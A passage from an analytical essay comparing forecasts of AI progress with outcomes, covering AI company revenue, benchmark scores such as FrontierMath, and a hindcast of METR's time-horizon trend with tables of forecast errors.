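Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

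Nearly half of the AI Digest respondents' error in forecasting revenue came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold from the corrected starting point.

A similar problem affects forecasts of how much people use AI at work. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, which was too low, as the actual share was 5.7%. But they had seen a starting value of 2%, which researchers later revised to 4.1%. The panellists therefore overestimated growth, since they expected the share to double and it rose by only about 40% from the revised value.

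According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. A forecast of little change in a large economy is usually right, so this success is weaker evidence of forecasters' skill than a correct forecast of rapid growth would be.

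The table compares the errors. Those marked "odds" are in log odds, and the rest are logarithms of ratios. The chip error comes from the hindcast described above.

| Kind | Quantity | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Quarterly AI chip sales in mid-2026 | 9 times actual sales | – | −2.2 |
| Capability | FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | +3.5 (odds) |
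| Capability | LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 (LEAP experts) | 14% | At least 33% | At least +1.1 (odds) |
| Capability | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 (odds) |
| Economic | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.6 |
| Economic | Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | $65 billion | +0.5 |
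| Economic | Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 (LEAP) | 4% | 5.7% | +0.4 |
| Public opinion | Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | 0.6% | −1.2 |

Converting forecast errors into time makes capability and revenue forecasts easier to compare. The AI Digest respondents' revenue error equaled about five months of growth at the 2025 rate. AI passed Todd's FrontierMath forecast at least a year early and the LEAP experts' 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro about five years early.

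### A hindcast of METR's time horizon

A simple hindcast can show how much of the error came from the choice of past data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 onwards. Ten of the models released by the end of 2024 advanced the frontier, which rose from a 50% time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. METR published these measurements in March 2025, so a forecaster could not have used them until a few months after the hindcast's starting date.

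The hindcast fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and uses that line's doubling time to extrapolate from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024. The results depend heavily on which models are used to fit the line.

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, since 2019 | 213 days | 2.6 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Seven, since March 2023 | 233 days | 2.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
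| Five, from 2024 only | 115 days | 8.5 hours | 48 hours |
| Actual | – | About 12 hours | About 40 hours |

The February result is METR's highly uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. For November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

A trend fitted to the whole record would have made the November forecast too low by a factor of six. On that trend, models would not have reached 40 hours until May 2028, about 18 months after they did. A trend fitted to the five models from 2024 would have put the date within about a month of the actual one.

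Fitting the trend to a shorter window did not always improve the forecast. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 gives a slightly slower trend than the whole record, because horizons rose little between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Only a forecaster who looked at 2024 alone would have seen the acceleration, and that window contains five models, too few to establish it. The 95% range for the doubling time in that window is 73 to 272 days, which includes the long-run rate. Over that range, the forecast horizon for November 2026 varies from 4 hours to nearly 600 hours.

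A forecaster could also have taken the midpoint between the whole-record and 2024-only forecasts. Todd describes doing roughly this in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 18 hours, which was too low by a factor of 2.2. If growth had returned to its old rate, 18 hours would have been too high by a factor of 2.7.

The comparison is less exact because METR changed its tasks and methods during this period. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which cut the original GPT-4's estimated time horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's by 55%. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a later mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. These changes are much smaller than the sixfold error from using the whole record.

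On the original tasks, which also allow a like-for-like check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025. Extrapolating from the whole record would have predicted 2.1 hours, and extrapolating from the 2024 models would have predicted 5.5 hours.

### Shocks, a break or a discounted trend

Time horizon forecasts based on the whole record were 2.3 times too low in November 2025, 4.6 times too low in February 2026 and 6 times too low in November 2026. These growing errors point to a structural break rather than heavy-tailed shocks, which would have produced isolated jumps that the time horizon did not show. Growth since the break has been steady. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months), close to the 115 days in the 2024 data.

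Mathematics is a better candidate for a large shock. FrontierMath scores rose by 1.1 in log odds during 2025, from 18.7% for OpenAI's o3 to 40.7%, and then by 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. Extending the 2025 pace would have given only 67% at the end of 2026, so even a forecaster who fully accepted the recent trend would have been surprised.

A prediction market also underestimated how fast models would progress on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach at least 90% by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). One such event is not enough to establish a heavy tail, and because models have nearly completed the test, it cannot show whether the faster progress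 will last.

For forecasts made before 2025, a structural break is the most plausible explanation. The faster trend had barely begun, and the hindcast shows that it could not be distinguished from the old one using the data available at the end of 2024. Forecasters had good reason to give the old rate substantial weight, and the same decision would have been right for DNA sequencing.

That explanation works less well for LEAP's time-horizon forecasts in spring 2026. METR had reported in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The panel started from a record of 1.5 hours on 20 April. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year implies a doubling time of 216 days, longer than METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days. Extending the 131-day rate would have given 5.8 hours.

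The experts' longer forecast fell even further below the trend. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings, so even if it happened at the end of 2030, each doubling would take almost two years, more than three times as long as in METR's full record. Some panellists may have expected companies to run short of money or computation. If progress slows sharply, the experts' forecasts for 2030 could still prove more accurate than their forecasts for 2026.

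People who expected faster progress were also slow to adjust. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is harder to attribute to discounting, because there was little earlier trend to discount. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though most measures had been behind the scenario that summer. The acceleration could be a second break or a temporary surge, and a few months of data from one company are not enough to tell which.

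A forecaster can update the probabilities of two possible trends as each new model is tested. Suppose someone at the end of 2024 thought the 213-day and 115-day doubling times equally likely, and expected measured horizons to differ from the true trend by a typical factor of 1.5. Claude Opus 4.5's result on the original tasks would have raised the probability of the faster trend to about 90% by November 2025, five months before LEAP asked its panel about time horizons.
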